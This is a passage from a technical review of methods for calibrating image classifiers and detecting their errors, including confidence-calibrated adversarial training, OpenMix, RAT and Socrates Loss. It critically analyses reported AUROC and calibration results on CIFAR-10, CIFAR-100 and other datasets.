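Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any color value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. An ordinary attack on a cat photograph is designed only to lower the probability of "cat". The result might be 0.1 for cat and 0.45 each for dog and fox, which a confidence threshold would reject. The CCAT attack is designed to reach something like 0.9 for dog, because only a confident error passes the threshold.

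The network then trains on the attacked image with a blend of the correct label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K} \qquad\qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, so the target probability for the correct class falls quickly as the image is altered. With ten classes, it is 1 on the unaltered image, 0.41 after a tenth of the permitted change, and about 0.10 from half the permitted change onward.

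In use, the classifier rejects any input for which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

Training a classifier to be unsure about adversarial examples should carry over to unfamiliar attacks better than training it to be certain of the correct class. A network trained to predict "cat" confidently everywhere within $\epsilon$ of a photograph can't sensibly extend that confidence to larger changes, which may turn the image into another animal. Low confidence is reasonable almost anywhere between the classes, so the network can extend it beyond $\epsilon$.

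Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) also provably avoids a conflict in standard adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of one cat image, seen 70% of the time, and one dog image exactly $\epsilon$ away. The attack can turn each image into the other, so standard adversarial training gives both images contradictory labels. The network learns to predict "cat" for both, with a 30% error rate. CCAT classifies both correctly because it labels the attacked copies as equally cat and dog, so only the unaltered copies affect which class is predicted. But the optimal confidence is 0.85 on the cat and 0.65 on the dog, even though both predictions are always correct. CCAT sets the target by how far the attack moved the image, regardless of whether the network got it wrong, so it also lowers confidence in correct predictions.

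### What gets past the threshold

The table gives error rates among accepted CIFAR-10 images, except in the first row. For the attacks, an image counts as accepted if any permitted altered version of it passes the threshold, and as an error if any version that passes is misclassified.

| Test images | Normal training | Half-clean adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
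| Unaltered | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Attack used in training ($L_\infty$ up to 0.03) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Larger attack ($L_\infty$ up to 0.06) | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$ attack (total length up to 2) | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Attack on at most 10 pixels | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used to train both, but much better against most other attacks. Both failed when the training attack was doubled in size.

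The results on unaltered images matter more for most uses. These error rates imply that a threshold rejecting 1% of correct predictions also rejects about 37% of the CCAT network's errors, compared with 13% of the normal network's and 9% of the adversarially trained network's. The CCAT network makes more errors in total, but fewer get past the threshold, about 64 per 1,000 images compared with 73 for the normal network. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold rejected about three in ten errors for both CCAT and normal training, so CCAT's better separation of errors from correct predictions on CIFAR-10 may not generalize to other datasets.

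The 52.2% error rate for the $L_2$ attack can't be the true worst case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and changing each by 0.03, the familiar attack's limit, gives an $L_2$ length of $0.03\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66$. The $L_2$ attack allows a length of up to 2, so it can make every change the familiar attack can. The familiar attack produced an error rate of 68.4%, so the true $L_2$ figure must be at least about 65%, allowing for small differences in how many images pass the threshold. The same contradiction appears on SVHN, where Stutz and colleagues report a lower error rate for the $L_2$ attack (29.0%) than for the familiar one (39.1%).

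So the $L_2$ search by Stutz and colleagues missed many errors, even though it combined several attacks with many restarts. A CCAT network's output is nearly flat at the edge of the permitted range, which gives an attacker little slope to follow. On SVHN, the best single attack against CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all the attacks combined produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this to mean that CCAT is harder to attack. It also means that any quick test will make CCAT look safer than it is, much as extreme underconfidence hid the weaknesses of text classifiers in the experiments of Raina and colleagues.

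CCAT probably still beats adversarial training on $L_2$ attacks, since 98.4% is already close to the worst possible result. But well over half of the attacked images get a wrong answer above the threshold, so neither network would be safe against an attacker.

### Altered images that deserve confidence

Inverse adversarial training takes the opposite approach. It uses the altered images described earlier that a network classifies correctly but with little confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* finds them by minimizing the ordinary loss plus five times the cross-entropy to equal probabilities. With ten classes, this sum is lowest when the correct class has probability 0.25 and each of the others has 0.083. The network then trains on the altered image with its full correct label.

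CCAT and inverse adversarial training have conflicting targets. For a photograph of a cat that has been changed as much as permitted, CCAT trains the network to assign equal probability to every class, while inverse adversarial training trains it to be certain that the image shows a cat. If the animal is still plainly a cat, certainty is the better answer for that image, but a network trained to be uncertain about nearby images is easier to protect by rejecting low-confidence predictions.

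In the 2025 paper, CCAT was more vulnerable than adversarial training to attacks that lower confidence in right answers. Under PGD, CCAT had the best calibration score of all the methods because its confidence stayed low regardless of its accuracy. A network can score this well by being wrong and unsure about nearly every attacked image. Combining adversarial and inverse adversarial training gave about the same accuracy under PGD as adversarial training alone, and also protected confidence in right answers.

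The comparison is weaker than the original evaluation of CCAT because it attacked the predictions with ordinary PGD rather than an attack designed to produce confident errors. The paper is also unfinished, with two empty results tables. One of its completed experiments suggests that the low-confidence images depend on quirks of a single network. Images made for a ResNet-18 gave that network a signed calibration error of −0.69, but the error was close to zero on two other networks.

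### Learning from the network's own errors

ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the *correct* class. If the classifier labels a dog as a cat with confidence 0.844 and gives "dog" a probability of 0.114, the second network's target for that image is 0.114. When the classifier is right, the target is its confidence. In use, the second network's output replaces the classifier's confidence, so it can lower the score of an error without changing any predictions.

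*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this approach is limited by the shortage of training errors described in the last section. A second network trained on the classifier's training images gets almost no low targets, so it can score well by always giving high confidence. Holding back some labelled data would supply errors but leave less data for training the classifier.

Zhu and colleagues compared their own method with ConfidNet on VGG-16, an older network that still makes enough training errors for ConfidNet to learn from. Even with those errors available, ConfidNet was only slightly better than ordinary softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.921 compared with 0.912 on CIFAR-10, and 0.872 compared with 0.859 on CIFAR-100.

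Correctness ranking loss gets around part of the shortage by using the network's training history. It counts how often the network has classified each image correctly so far, then compares pairs of images and penalizes the network if it is more confident about the one with the worse record. If the network got one photograph right in 195 of 200 passes and another in 150, it should be less confident about the second, even if it now classifies both correctly.

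An error from early in training is therefore still useful after the network has memorized the image. But images that the network learned on the first pass and never missed again have identical records, so the records can't rank them. A record also measures how hard a training image was to learn, which is only a proxy for how likely the network is to fail on a similar new image.

The guess seems fairly good. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ranking loss raised the AUROC of a ResNet-110 from 0.901 to 0.936, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.6%. For a DenseNet, AUROC rose only from 0.931 to 0.937.

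### Mixing in unrelated pictures

If a network makes too few errors to train on, an engineer can use other inputs that should get low confidence. Outlier exposure, an earlier method, trains the network to give every class equal probability on pictures from outside its classes. This works well for recognizing unfamiliar objects, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made errors on familiar classes harder to detect. When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of a WideResNet's correct predictions on CIFAR-10, it also accepted 30.2% of the errors after ordinary training and 38.8% after outlier exposure. The method had also lowered the network's confidence in its correct predictions, which brought it closer to the confidence in its errors.

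OpenMix adds a "reject" class to the network's outputs and blends each outlier, a picture unrelated to the original classes, with a normal training image. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% outlier gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 reject". The network trains on these blends alongside ordinary images. In use, the classifier chooses its answer only from the original classes and takes the highest probability among them as its confidence.

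For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from a set of 300,000 random images, with pictures of the CIFAR classes removed. None of them was an image the network had misclassified. Zhu and colleagues argue that errors tend to fall in sparse regions between the classes, and that the blends fill these regions with examples the network should doubt. Blending with random noise also helped, which fits this explanation, but blending with real pictures worked better.

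Both changes were necessary. These are the results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 |
| Reject class, unblended outliers | 94.0% | 0.912 |
| Blended outliers, no reject class | 93.8% | 0.871 |
| OpenMix | 95.0% | 0.921 |

Without a reject class, the part of each label that represents doubt has to be assigned to the real classes. Mixup assigns it to the second image's class, and the version without a reject class spreads it evenly. Both made separation worse. A reject class can take that part of the label instead, which avoids making the real classes look alike.

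Zhu and colleagues' figures imply that a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the WideResNet's correct predictions would also accept about 123 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training, and about 63 after OpenMix. Around 60% of this drop comes from higher accuracy, since OpenMix cut total errors from 409 to 284. The rest comes from better separation of right and wrong predictions by confidence. On CIFAR-100, accepted errors fall from about 1,090 to 955, and about four-fifths of that drop comes from higher accuracy.

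OpenMix improved the separation of correct from incorrect predictions more under severe corruption, raising the average AUROC from 0.733 to 0.804 across 15 kinds of corruption. It also improved the results of correctness ranking loss and of training that seeks flat minima, so these methods seem to help in different ways.

### Distance to the boundary as confidence

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) replaces softmax confidence with an image's distance from the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the network's prediction. Correctly classified images tend to be farther from the boundary than misclassified ones, so a short distance suggests that the prediction may be wrong. Dividing all the logits by a temperature doesn't change this distance, so a method can't improve it just by shrinking the logits. The distance isn't a probability, and converting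 it into one, such as a 90% chance of being right, requires fitting the relationship between the two on labelled data.

Yan and Weng find the distance by computing the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then trying larger and smaller steps in that direction until they locate the point where the prediction flips. A faster version divides the gap between the top two logits by the rate at which the gap closes. It processed 825 images a second, compared with 60 for the step search and 952 for softmax confidence.

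Adversarial training should increase the distance, and in their test on a ResNet-18 it did so for right and wrong predictions alike:

| Training | Median distance, right | Median distance, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 0.825 |
| Reversed adversarial | 0.00025 | 0.00005 | 0.825 |

Reversed adversarial training alters each image to make it *easier* to classify. It shortened the distances for both groups, and again AUROC hardly moved.

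Radius Aware Training (RAT) combines the two. If the network classifies a training image correctly, RAT attacks the image in the usual way. If the network gets it wrong, RAT alters the image to lower the loss on the correct label. This should push correct predictions away from the decision boundary and leave wrong ones close to it. The second step resembles A3T's treatment of misclassified images, but A3T used it to improve robustness rather than to detect errors.

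Yan and Weng compared RAT with OpenMix on five combinations of network and images. The table gives AUROCs:

| Network and images | Ordinary, softmax | OpenMix, softmax | RAT, softmax | RAT, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.867 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
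| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

RAT used no extra images and roughly matched OpenMix, which used 300,000 for the CIFAR datasets and 1.8 million for ImageNet. On ImageNet, neither method improved AUROC by as much as half a percentage point, and distance did worse than plain softmax confidence.

OpenMix's benefit also depends on the baseline. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, OpenMix had an AUROC of 0.921 in both papers. That was higher than the 0.901 of Zhu and colleagues' ordinary network, but slightly lower than the 0.924 of Yan and Weng's, which was more accurate than Zhu and colleagues'.

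It is doubtful that RAT works for the reason its design suggests. When Yan and Weng used distance as the score for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.926 after ordinary training, 0.955 after adversarial training and 0.959 after RAT. Adversarial training alone gave nearly the whole gain, and results varied by 0.003 to 0.007 between runs, so RAT's remaining advantage could be chance. On ResNet-18, by contrast, adversarial training didn't help at all. The shortage of training errors may partly explain why RAT added so little on the WideResNet, because once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, RAT almost always applies the usual attack. RAT's training also included mixup, which makes the effect of treating errors differently harder to isolate.

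In one test, Yan and Weng discarded all predictions below a softmax confidence threshold, then measured how well each score separated right from wrong predictions among the rest. Every score did worse as the threshold rose, but the distance score declined the least. Distance may therefore be most useful for detecting errors made with high softmax confidence.

### An output for "don't know"

In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2020) train a network on its own errors. They first train an ordinary classifier and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then relabel all of these images "reject", add a reject output to the network, and continue training on the relabelled images alone. The reject output's weights all start at zero, and this further training can change every weight in the network.

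They report no errors among the accepted predictions in any of these tests:

| Test | Test items | Errors before | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 1.8% | 10.1% |
| Banknotes | 137 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | 81 | 3.7% | 13.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,991 | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Most of these test sets are too small to provide strong evidence. The breast cancer classifier made one error before the change. After it, the classifier made no errors on the about 51 items it accepted, which is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. The digit results are stronger evidence, because zero errors in about 1,900 accepted images puts the upper bound on the error rate near 0.16%, well below the original rate.

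Even there, Tran and Aygun leave out the key comparison. They don't report how many errors they would have caught by rejecting the 84 digits the original network was least confident about, which might also have caught all 11. They object that some errors have confidence above 0.95, so a threshold would have to reject far too many digits, but they give no figures to show this.

The second round of training also needs a stopping rule, because it contains only one label and the network will reject everything if training runs long enough. Tran and Aygun acknowledge this and leave the rule to future work. The number of training passes therefore acts as a hidden threshold for rejection, and the zeros would be less impressive if Tran and Aygun had chosen that number by looking at the test results.

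The method depends on the original network making some errors, but not too many. On the banknotes, the reject rate could reach 50% when the original network was less than 91% accurate. Tran and Aygun warn that with very few errors, the network may not learn what its future mistakes look like. More classes also raised the reject rate. With five digits, a single reject output rejected more than half of the images. Giving each class its own reject output reduced this to 9.8%, still with no errors, but the rate was much higher with all ten digits.

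Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an "unknown" class without collecting errors separately. For each training image, their loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\Bigl[t\ln p_y+\beta\,(1-t)\ln p_u\Bigr] \qquad\qquad \beta=\max_{k\ne y}p_k-p_u$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_u$ that of the unknown class. The factor $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. The number $t$ starts at 1 and moves toward $p_y$, becoming $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)p_y$ after each pass.

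Suppose the network keeps assigning a probability of only 0.1 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $t$ falls below 0.5 after eight passes, and more than half of the target has moved to "unknown". The penalty $\beta$ is large if the network scores some wrong class much higher than "unknown", and zero if "unknown" scores highest among the classes other than "dog". The errors used to train doubt therefore come from a running record of the network's own predictions on its training images.

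That record improves as the network memorizes the training data. If the network eventually gives the dog a probability of 0.99, $t$ rises back toward 1 and the unknown term shrinks. In Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues' measurements, $\beta$ was highest early in training and fell afterwards. Like correctness ranking loss, Socrates Loss gets most of its information about errors before the network has fitted the data.

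The calibration results for Socrates Loss are good but uneven. A VGG-16 trained with it on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 3.5% at 71.3% accuracy, while the most accurate competing method had an ECE of 11.9% at 72.4% accuracy. On SVHN, though, the older Self-Adaptive Training, which also uses an unknown class, had an ECE of 0.6% compared with 2.5% for Socrates Loss, at almost the same accuracy. Fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with Socrates Loss left it underconfident, with an ECE of 5.3%, while the best alternative had an ECE of 0.6% and was slightly more accurate.

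Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also applied post-hoc corrections to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and report that Socrates Loss still performed better. Temperature scaling didn't improve the Socrates networks. They attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfidence, but it can also raise confidence if the temperature is below 1. Correcting each class separately helped in most cases, so the remaining miscalibration probably differed between classes. They evaluated accuracy and calibration, but not how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, so we don't know whether the unknown class makes errors easier to find.

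### Lowering confidence after training

Two other methods adjust the classifier's confidence after training, without changing the classifier. Unlike temperature scaling, they adjust the confidence of each prediction based on how likely it is to be wrong.

In *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for signs of error by running the classifier on copies of the image that are rotated, turned gray or shifted in color. If the probabilities change a lot, the original prediction is more likely to be wrong. A small network takes these probabilities and outputs a temperature for that image. The temperature doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change how images rank by confidence, so it can help separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

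The small network is trained on held-out images, where the classifier does make errors. Its loss is the gap between the corrected confidence and a target, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier gives a cat photograph 0.412 for "cat" and 0.455 for a wrong class. A correction trained with cross-entropy raises the confidence in the wrong class to 0.538, while one trained with this loss lowers it to 0.292.

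But this loss doesn't reward calibration. Liu and colleagues' analysis uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. A small network that minimized it perfectly would assign confidence 1 to every prediction more likely to be right than wrong. Among predictions with a 70% chance of being right, 30% would then be errors made at full confidence. Their small network can't minimize the error perfectly because it has only limited information, and they report competitive calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. The risk of overconfidence would grow if the network got better at its task.

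Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, judge each prediction by how well the classifier did on similar images. They find the 20 held-out images whose internal features are closest to the new image's, and check how much probability the classifier gave to the correct class on each. If it did badly on these neighbors, more classes count as plausible for the new image. A prediction passes only if its class is the only plausible one.

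Predictions that pass get ordinary isotonic regression. For those that fail, the method fits a correction that pulls each probability $p$ toward $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The target is $\beta p + (1-\beta)/K$, and $\beta$ is now a fixed mixing weight. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.65$, a confidence of 0.95 drops to about 0.65, which is low enough to send the image to a person.

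How well this works depends on how accurately the flags identify errors. With a pretrained BiT network on CIFAR-10, the method flagged 14.5% of predictions. Gharoun and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.8% for the flagged group. This must be the share of flagged predictions that were right, because only then do the flagged and unflagged groups average out to the network's overall accuracy of about 91%, although they treat it as the accuracy of the flags. So about a third of the flagged predictions were errors, which is nearly four times the network's overall error rate, and the method flagged about 55% of all errors. With a CoAtNet, it flagged only about 11% of errors. With BiT on CIFAR-100, it flagged about 95% of errors, but also more than 60% of the right predictions.

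Since two-thirds of the flagged CIFAR-10 predictions were right, pushing their confidence far down makes the network underconfident about them. ECE was 3.6%, compared with 0.5% for isotonic regression alone. Gharoun and colleagues intended this trade-off to reduce confident errors, and they report fewer than with isotonic regression. But the Brier score, which would improve with a real gain in separating right predictions from wrong ones, was also worse than with isotonic regression in five of their six comparisons. Calibrating the flagged group separately, without the extra push, would bring its average confidence down to about 0.67. A physician who reviews everything below 0.9 would then still see most of the flagged cases, with confidences that matched how often the predictions were right.

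## Do better calibration and fewer high-confidence errors make a classifier more reliable?

Better calibration makes a classifier's confidence a more accurate estimate of its chance of being right, but it often leaves the errors as hard to find as before. Some training methods that improve calibration make errors harder to find. How much this matters depends on how people use the confidence.

### Better calibrated, harder to check

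In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration, including mixup, label smoothing, a penalty on large logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. They then measured how well confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones.

These results are for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many errors per 10,000 test images pass a threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions.

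| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 9.5 | 247 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 16.3 | 216 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 25.9 | 282 |
| Penalty on large logits | 93.8% | 0.882 | 13.1 | 273 |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 9.9 | 254 |

Mixup and label smoothing also lowered AUROC for the two other networks in the study, and for all three on CIFAR-100. Focal loss is the clearest example of calibration improving without better separation. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ResNet-110's ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%, while AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.846.

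There are two exceptions, but the evidence for them is weak. Focal loss raised AUROC slightly for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, by about as much as AUROC varied between runs. It also lowered accuracy, so AURC still got worse. Mixup improved the same network's AURC on CIFAR-100 from 89.1 to 87.4, but only because it raised accuracy. The gap between the network's AURC and the best possible AURC at its accuracy widened from 49.7 to 53.4. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports separate runs in which neither exception appeared.

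Mixup has a much worse AUROC and AURC than ordinary training, yet fewer of its errors pass the threshold in the last column. Unequal coverage doesn't explain this, since both networks accept about 92% of all images there. Mixup must therefore do worse at lower coverage, with more errors among its most confident predictions. It would be a poor choice for a system that acts on only its most confident predictions without human review, but slightly better than ordinary training for one that sends the least confident 8% to a person.

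Temperature scaling fitted on validation images slightly worsened separation, lowering AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points in all six combinations of network and dataset. Even when Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on the test images, AUROC rose by less than 0.3 points.

### How training erases the difference between easy and hard images

Zhu and colleagues argue that these training methods penalize confidence on every example, which erases information about how hard each one is. This is close to the explanation given earlier for mixup's softened labels. In the earlier example of label smoothing, the target for the correct class is 0.91 whether the image is clear or blurred. An ordinary network might assign a confidence of 0.9999 to an easy image and 0.99 to a harder one. Those confidences are too high, but their order is useful. Label smoothing pulls both toward 0.91, and which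 one ranks higher then depends on small accidental differences.

Training a classifier toward the same confidence on different images makes its errors harder to detect, because wrong predictions that reach that confidence look the same as right ones. In the paper's plots, label smoothing clearly lowered the average confidence of right predictions during training, which brought it closer to that of wrong predictions. Lowering all confidences doesn't cause this problem if their order stays the same, as it nearly always does under temperature scaling.

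Methods for detecting images from unfamiliar classes often made errors on familiar classes harder to find too, but for a different reason. Logit normalization, Wei and colleagues' method for limiting the length of the logits, reduced the ResNet-110's AUROC for finding these errors on CIFAR-100 from 0.849 to 0.796. The best rule for catching errors is to reject images that could belong to more than one known class, whereas the best rule for catching unfamiliar images is to reject those that are rare in the training data relative to how common they are elsewhere. A photograph that could show either a cat or a dog may look ordinary, so the second rule can accept it even though the classifier is likely to misclassify it.

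### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues propose changing how training searches for the weights, without changing the labels. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which is called flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A right prediction with a wide margin over the other classes should stay the same when the weights change slightly, so they guessed that flat minima would better separate right predictions from wrong ones.

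They tested two existing ways to find flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it attacks the weights $\theta$ instead of the image. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta + \epsilon) \qquad\qquad \epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert}$$

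Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is simpler: it averages the weights that the network had at several points late in training. The table gives results for the same ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 3.83% | 0.901 | 9.5 | 247 |
| SAM | 94.8% | 2.55% | 0.942 | 4.9 | 173 |
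| SWA | 94.1% | 1.10% | 0.938 | 5.8 | 244 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.45% | 0.941 | 5.3 | 222 |

The network trained with both methods was about as accurate as the ordinary one, so nearly all of its improvement in AURC comes from better ranking. Its calibration also improved, so ranking and calibration can improve together. But in the last column, only SAM has a large advantage. With the combined method, 222 errors got through, about as many as with mixup, so most of its AURC gain must come from the more confident predictions.

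Zhu and colleagues also found that late in ordinary training, AUROC fell while accuracy on test images kept rising. Stopping early would have preserved the higher AUROC but lowered accuracy. With flat minima, AUROC kept improving until the end of training.

Gains were smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the combined method raised the ResNet-110's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.874. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised AUROC by 1.5 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.4 points for a ResNet-18. It also made two of three CIFAR-100 networks worse at detecting images from unfamiliar classes when they used ordinary softmax confidence.

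Flatness may not be the cause. Averaging weights may help for some of the same reasons that averaging several networks does, and the paper's theoretical argument bounds the error rate, not the quality of the ranking. Still, two quite different ways of finding flat minima gave similar gains in AUROC, which supports flatness as the explanation.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

One reply to these findings is that calibration should be left until after training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues split a proper score into calibration error and refinement error, and argue for reducing refinement error during training and calibration error afterwards. They show that the two errors usually reach their minimum at different points in training. Engineers often keep the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, which is a compromise that minimizes neither error.

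In a simple model, calibration can improve while the error rate stays the same. Suppose each of two equally common classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for both, and a linear classifier separates them. Its performance depends on $a$, which measures how close the direction of its weights is to the best direction, and $b$, which measures how widely its logits are spread. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $a = 2$ gives 15.9% errors whatever $b$ is. Refinement error also depends only on $a$. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when $b = a$. If training ends with $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the classifier is overconfident. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 calibrates it perfectly, but no temperature changes $a$, so the error rate and refinement error stay the same.

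Their procedure therefore fits a temperature after every pass through the training data, records the validation loss after scaling, keeps the version of the network for which that loss is lowest, and applies temperature scaling to it. In their example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this picks a later version than the usual rule, with higher loss before scaling but lower loss after.

The procedure gave a lower log loss on test images than the usual stopping rule followed by temperature scaling, in tests on two networks and three image collections with ten training runs for each combination. It also helped in most cases on 65 data tables with at least 10,000 rows each, for both boosted decision trees and neural networks. Results on smaller tables were noisier.

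This does much to resolve the problem that Zhu and colleagues found. Their results are evidence against improving calibration by flattening the confidences during training, but not against calibrating a finished network. Temperature scaling can't recover the ranking that is lost when confidences are flattened during training.

But refinement error reflects accuracy as well as error detection, so it can keep falling during the late phase in which Zhu and colleagues saw AUROC get worse. An engineer who mainly needs to catch errors could instead choose the version with the lowest AUGRC on held-out data, since AUGRC combines accuracy with the ranking of right and wrong predictions.

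### Does calibration itself impair error detection?

*Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that standard calibration inherently impairs error detection. VLMs are vision-language models such as CLIP. (This is a different Huang from the review of calibration methods.)

Their argument starts from a correct observation. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, the accuracy of the predictions above a threshold equals their mean confidence, which is below 1 unless every accepted prediction has a confidence of 1. They therefore propose aiming for an S-shaped reliability curve instead of the diagonal:

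$$\Psi(s)=\frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-0.5}{\lambda}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\lambda}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)} \qquad\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Psi(s)$ is the target accuracy at confidence $s$, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the curve steeper. With $\lambda = 0.1$, predictions at confidence 0.7 should be right 88.6% of the time. They prove that, for any confidence threshold over 0.5, predictions above the threshold are at least as accurate on this curve as on the diagonal, if the distribution of confidences is the same.

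Because of that condition, the proof doesn't show that calibration does harm. The proof compares two classifiers with the same confidences, one of which is right more often when its confidence is above 0.5, whereas calibrating a single classifier changes its confidences but not its predictions.

Relabeling a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences so that 0.886 becomes 0.70, 0.959 becomes 0.80, and so on along the curve gives it exactly the reliability curve that Huang and colleagues recommend. Accuracy above a threshold of 0.7 rises, but only because that threshold now accepts the predictions that a threshold of 0.886 accepted before. The predictions are still ranked in the same order by confidence, so AUROC, AURC and the number of errors at any given coverage don't change. The same is true of every rescaling that preserves this order, so such rescaling can neither impair nor improve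 error detection.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach the same conclusion in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* by breaking down the gap between a real classifier that can abstain and an ideal one into five sources, including ranking error. Calibration that preserved the order of confidence scores did little to close the gap, while corrections that also used each input's features improved the ranking. Temperature scaling can change this order when there are more than two classes, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that it rarely does.

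Calibration conflicts with separating right predictions from wrong ones in one case, when the confidence score is the largest softmax output. With $K$ classes, that output is at least $1/K$, so in a perfectly calibrated classifier at least one in $K$ predictions is right at every confidence level. Confidence therefore can't separate right from wrong perfectly unless there are no errors. A separate estimate of the chance of being right doesn't have this limit. It could be 0 for every error and 1 for every right prediction, which would also make it perfectly calibrated.

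Huang and colleagues' experiments also show little harm from calibration. Feature clipping, a recent calibration method, raised CLIP's average AUROC over six datasets from 0.779 to 0.785. Another method lowered AUROC on all six datasets, by 0.002 to 0.016, when tested on classes absent from the calibration data, but it retrains part of the model's text input, so it does more than rescale confidence.

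Their own method raised average AUROC to 0.835, using 16 labelled images per class. Like Liu and colleagues' method in the previous section, it trains a small network to choose a separate temperature for each image, which can greatly change how the images rank by confidence. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve. The part of their loss that rewards certainty on right predictions and uniform probabilities on wrong ones raised average AUROC to 0.827 by itself, about 85% of the improvement. The full method gained only about half a percentage point on classes that the small network hadn't seen in training.

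### Which property matters for which decision

Consider a system that can either accept a prediction or pay a person to check it. If an unnoticed error costs 1 and a check costs $c$, the cheapest policy is Chow's rule, which accepts a prediction when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1-c$$

Suppose a missed error costs \$200 and a check costs \$10. Then $c = 0.05$, and the system should accept predictions with at least a 95% chance of being right.

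The three invented classifiers from the section on measurement each make 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90. B gives 800 predictions, including 8 errors, a confidence of 0.99 and the rest 0.54. C gives the same two groups 0.95 and 0.64. At a threshold of 0.95, A sends everything to a person, which costs \$10,000. C's calibration error doesn't affect its cost at this threshold, because it accepts the same 800 predictions as B. Each costs \$1,600 in missed errors and \$2,000 in checks.

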